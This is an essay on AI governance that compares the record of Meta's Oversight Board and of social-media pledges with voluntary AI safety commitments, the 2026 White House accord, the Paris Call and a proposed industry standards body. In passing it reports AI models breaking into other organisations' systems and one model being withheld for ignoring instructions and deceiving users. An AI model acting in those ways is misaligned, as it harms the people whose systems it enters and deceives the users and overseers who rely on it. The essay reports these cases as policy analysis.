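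Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines partial implementation broadly. The company can record it when it agrees with a recommendation's overall aim and has done, or will do, related work. A clearer notification to users also counts as much as a change to a central policy. Platformer, a technology newsletter, has reported that the Board needs data from Meta to tell whether the company is following its advice, and that Meta doesn't always provide it.

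The rate also leaves out decisions that never reach the Board. When Meta ended its US fact-checking in January 2025, it also removed hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* explains that Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and relied on people to report them. Meta did not consult the Board about these changes, which were among the largest in the Board's lifetime.

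The Board responded that April with rulings in 11 cases. It said Meta had acted hastily and had given no sign of considering the effect on human rights (Milmo, 2025, *Meta's moderation changes were too hasty, oversight board says*). It also asked Meta to find out how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people, to reduce that harm, and to report on its work. Meta would not commit to this. When the Board asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules, Meta replied that it was "assessing feasibility", as Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports. That is one of Meta's official response categories, and it lets the company respond to a recommendation without accepting or rejecting it.

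Meta did ask the Board about its next step, expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. By September 2026, Meta was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking, and it had said that it wanted them to become its standard approach. The Board urged Meta to keep fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

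The legal scholar Evelyn Douek identified the Board's underlying weakness before these events, in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. She writes that the Board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do, yet academics and journalists treat it with remarkable respect. Critics also worry that this respect shields Meta from regulation. Yoshino says he has seen no evidence of that, and the EU did pass the Digital Services Act while the Board was operating. He thinks people should compare the Board with having no Board. It does well by that standard, but Douek's point still holds, because Meta has obeyed every ruling on a post while keeping the larger decisions for itself.

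### Who controls the Board's future

The trust protects the Board's existing money but can't make Meta contribute more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might end funding after 2028. Meta had already cut the budget significantly and planned further cuts, and staff expected layoffs. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

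In May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the Board would receive extra money to keep it running through 2028. Platformer put the amount at $13 million, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). That was a tenth of Meta's initial contribution. The payment removed the immediate danger to the Board but did not guarantee funding after 2028.

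Other clients could make the Board less dependent on Meta, and some AI companies had privately said they were open to working with it. The Board began talks with Meta about taking on such clients in autumn 2025, because Meta has to approve changes to the governing documents. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, published in April 2026, reported that Meta had so far declined to move forward. Meta had agreed to amendments before, including one that let the trust fund a new body for settling moderation disputes in Europe. This time the possible clients were Meta's competitors in AI, and Board members had received confidential briefings about how Meta works for five years.

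Rival social media companies had already turned the Board down. Yoshino says they saw it as controlled by Meta and didn't want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free, so they had little reason to pay to be bound by them. Several platforms gave Klonick a simpler explanation, that their reputations weren't bad enough to need a board.

The Board has since offered AI companies unsolicited advice. In July 2026 it published research suggesting that leading AI models might restrict free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described this as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. The Board is also preparing guidance on chatbots for teenagers. In October it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design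 It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

### Boards for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their funding would be irrevocable. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. They would judge a company against standards that it can't rewrite when convenient, such as human rights law or a charter it has committed to in advance. Some rulings would bind the company and others would be advisory, but it would have to respond publicly to both.

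The Oversight Board itself has most of these features, with gaps that its own history has exposed.

| Feature | What the Board has | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable funding | A trust holds the money, and Meta can't withdraw it | Meta is the main funder and decides whether to pay more |
| Independent members | 20 members from around the world on fixed terms, whom Meta can't fire | Facebook chose the first few, who helped to choose the rest |
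| Outside standards | International human rights law | Meta can still rewrite its own rules, as it did in January 2025 |
| Published reasons | Rulings are public, and Meta must answer recommendations publicly | The Board relies on Meta for data on what it has changed |
| Binding decisions | Meta must follow rulings on single posts | Policy recommendations remain advice |

Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, he would have several companies fund it and have it cover many platforms, though he would not want one body to have all the authority. He doubts that AI companies will set up anything similar until they face a crisis as large as the one that led to the Board.

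Some weaker arrangements already exist. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, note that OpenAI has a mental health council whose advice is non-binding. All but one of its members, a Briton, were based in North America, although people use OpenAI's products in more than 150 countries.

Anthropic has gone further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to hold the company to its mission. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but say it operates with almost no transparency. Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs it, trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override them. Yoshino and Lemos also object that Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's published principles for its AI model, has no enforcement mechanism.

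The trust's appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors, a power the Oversight Board has never had over Meta. In principle, they could change the policy of the whole company. Klonick doubts how well such powers hold up under pressure, and points to OpenAI, whose directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. The employees revolted, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

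## Does the record carry over to frontier AI?

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have graded some of those promises, so we can judge the companies by their own record as well as social media's.

### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary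 Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it would treat as severe and how it would manage them.

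The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is about 300 words long, followed on 29 September 2026, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

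President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House confirmed that it has no legal force. Accounts differ on who signed it, and only six companies are reliably identified: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names Trump and an executive from each, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the same six companies. *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (2026), a commentary from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, puts the number at about two dozen industry representatives.

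Six weeks later Emmanuel Macron, who had launched the Christchurch Call with Jacinda Ardern, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the list was still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for nine governments, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Call contains no shared limits on risk, and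 the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

### Can outsiders check the promises?

Wang and colleagues tried to check the 2023 commitments from the outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two scorers independently judged all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

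OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 52%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security has some reason to keep quiet about it, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own. But companies could safely disclose some of their security measures. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they control access to their models.

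Some of the high scores are also less meaningful than they look. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-made content was 92%, but half the companies developed no audio or image models and so passed automatically. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Every company also reported what its models could do, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, the market already encourages.

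The two companies with the highest scores, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also the two whose models broke into outside systems in 2026. This suggests that a good disclosure score is weak evidence that a company's controls will hold. It doesn't prove that their promises were empty, since companies with more capable models have more that can go wrong. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, according to Basu. A researcher would have been unlikely to learn this from OpenAI's published documents.

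The accord's outside auditors could do better, because they would presumably see inside the company. However, their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. The companies also set the standards among themselves. Platforms defined some of their own benchmarks in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, and this was a weakness even though the law required those audits.

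The Paris Call's written commitments go further. Its signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. But developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the Call doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. Official copies also differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy omits the word.

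Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success, fit each company's role, and require a report after, say, six months. They also want companies to explain what they changed because of a pledge. The lack of such explanations made the Munich accord hard to assess.

### Do promises survive pressure?

Twitter left the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation after a change of owner. The clearest AI case involves competition rather than new ownership. In 2018, after its employees protested against a US military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021, which seemed to signal a return to national security work, and dismissed employees who protested against it. In early 2025, Google removed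 the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

Wildeford, an AI policy analyst who wrote from the Paris summit that month, accepts that Google may have been right to change course. The pledge also concerned how people would use AI rather than whether the models were safe, and Google had made it alone. But it lasted about seven years, and Google needed only an announcement to end it. Google dropped its fact-checks in search results just as easily.

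Wildeford describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would all be better off if every one of them were careful, but each can gain by moving faster while the others hold back. TikTok followed the same logic when it agreed to keep its fact-checking measures only if similar services kept theirs. A joint pledge ought to help if each company can see what its rivals are doing, but that requires the kind of outside checks that most of these pledges lack.

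Some companies have also kept their word. Around the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all released safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its own. Wildeford took this as a sign that the industry was serious. But publishing a document is easier than holding back a finished product. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had ignored instructions and deceived users, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. This is better evidence of restraint, but it is still imperfect because customers would not have wanted such a model either. Stronger evidence would be a company withholding a model its customers were eager to buy while a rival was selling a similar one.

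The companies' 2023 commitments were never formally cancelled, even though Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. But the companies had made them to the Biden White House, which had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, and they carry less weight now that it is gone. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as coming full circle in 17 months.

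Calling a commitment "voluntary" can also mislead when the government has other ways of getting what it wants. That same month, the administration forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models on national security grounds. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that this kind of threat may be effective but is not democratic, and mainly protects the interests of the US government. Social media companies faced political pressure over the four earlier pledges, but nothing comparable. An AI company may therefore keep a promise that carries no legal penalty because it fears other government action, and that pressure could disappear or change direction with the next administration.

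### Do voluntary promises help law or delay it?

Wildeford makes the best case for starting with voluntary steps. Good rules are hard to write in advance, especially for poorly studied harms, and a bad rule can block useful work for years. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before US regulators built on them. On this view, some companies try a practice, others copy it, and legislators then require it of the rest.

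He adds that voluntary commitments can matter in court before any new law exists. To decide whether a company was negligent, judges often look at what similar companies do. If most AI developers test their models for a certain danger, one that doesn't may find it harder to defend itself. Existing laws also cover some misuse, and the fines over the fake Biden robocalls did not depend on the Munich accord. The political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million under a 1991 US law on recorded calls, and the company that carried them was fined $1 million.

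The laws passed so far give this argument some support. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require frameworks, set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Seoul signatories had already promised to publish similar frameworks, so legislators could require them knowing that companies were able to write them.

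California can also fine a developer that fails to follow its own published framework, a risk that no signatory of the four content pledges faced at the start. The weakness is that the company writes the framework. Platforms cut the number of measures they had accepted under the EU Code by 31% as audits approached. AI companies might respond to the new laws similarly, by promising less or by wording their commitments so that they are hard to break, but it is too early to know.

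The EU took a different route for general-purpose AI, pairing binding rules with a voluntary code. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and a code of practice explaining how developers could comply came out in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies and others, whereas industry had written most of the 2018 Code on disinformation. Developers can choose whether to sign, but the Act requires those with the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Security was where companies had scored worst on their promises to the White House.

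Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refused to sign the 2018 Code would have had no further obligation, but a developer that refuses to sign this one must still show some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord, which has no legal force, with EU fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The EU's approach is co-regulation from the start, which avoids the years in which the disinformation code had no regulator behind it. X's long dispute over its fine shows, however, that regulators can be slow to use their power to fine companies.

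The argument that voluntary promises delay legislation is strongest for the US federal government. More than three years after the first White House commitments, its response to the 2026 break-ins was another voluntary accord. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that the companies got what they wanted by warning of catastrophe and then having the president approve rules they had helped to shape. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

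None of this shows that Congress would have acted without the pledges. The 2023 commitments also did not stop California or New York from legislating. A pledge's effect on legislation seems to depend on whether lawmakers treat it as a first draft of a law or as a substitute for one.

### The proposed standards body

The companies' own plan for a standards body could fall on either side of that line. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

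OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By the end of the month, the project was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

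As a model for AI, FINRA is more demanding than the term "self-regulatory body" suggests. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so they can't simply leave as Twitter left the EU Code. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without those powers would be more like the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which shares useful tools but can't compel a company to do anything.

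Getting every major company to join a standards body is already a problem. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out, the members would have to accept delays that a competitor could avoid. The companies may also need government permission to cooperate, which platforms did not need when they shared hashes of terrorist videos. Anthropic has asked for a legally secure way to coordinate the pace of model releases with its rivals, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law.

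### How the harms differ

Much of the fight over content moderation was about what counted as harm. People disagreed about whether a post was disinformation or political opinion, and a platform that removed too much also did damage. By contrast, few people defend a right to build a biological weapon, which should make AI promises easier to write and enforce. The content record offers some support for this, since the Christchurch Call, which dealt with terrorist violence, produced closer cooperation than the EU Code did on disinformation. But experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and what would count as a warning of one, and AI companies also face plenty of ordinary disputes about speech.

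The comparison is less comforting when we consider when platforms improved. A platform can take down a video after someone reports it, and can get faster with practice. People who believe that moderation improved over the years can point to the Buffalo shooting, where the streaming platform Twitch said it cut off the broadcast less than two minutes after the violence began, and to the more specific 2022 version of the EU Code. Both improvements came after something had gone wrong. Wildeford compares this with the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He writes that if the dam had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to pass the law.

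Voluntary promises therefore carry more risk in AI than they did on social media, at least for the worst harms. Wildeford also worries about speed, because aviation had decades to turn good practice into rules and AI does not have that long. He supports voluntary commitments as a start but thinks governments may have to step in earlier than usual and accept that they will get some things wrong.

The events of 2026 weaken this argument slightly. Wildeford feared that a powerful system might fail without warning, but the break-ins were serious failures that companies and governments survived and could learn from. AI developers can also test a model before they release it, whereas social media platforms cannot review posts before users write them. Both points favour early action, but warnings and test results help only if someone acts on them.

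Platforms handle billions of posts, so even a sincere company makes many mistakes. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an auditor or regulator could examine each one closely, and six executives can meet together at the White House. That makes a good agreement more practical than anything the EU Code attempted, but it also makes each absence more dangerous. If a small platform ignores the Christchurch Call, some copies of a video stay online, but a single frontier developer that ignores a safety pledge could cause the disaster the others agreed to prevent.

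The group of developers who control the most dangerous models may not stay small. Some companies publish their model weights, and users who download them can remove the safeguards. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledge this risk. Promises by a few large developers work best while those developers control who can run the most dangerous models.
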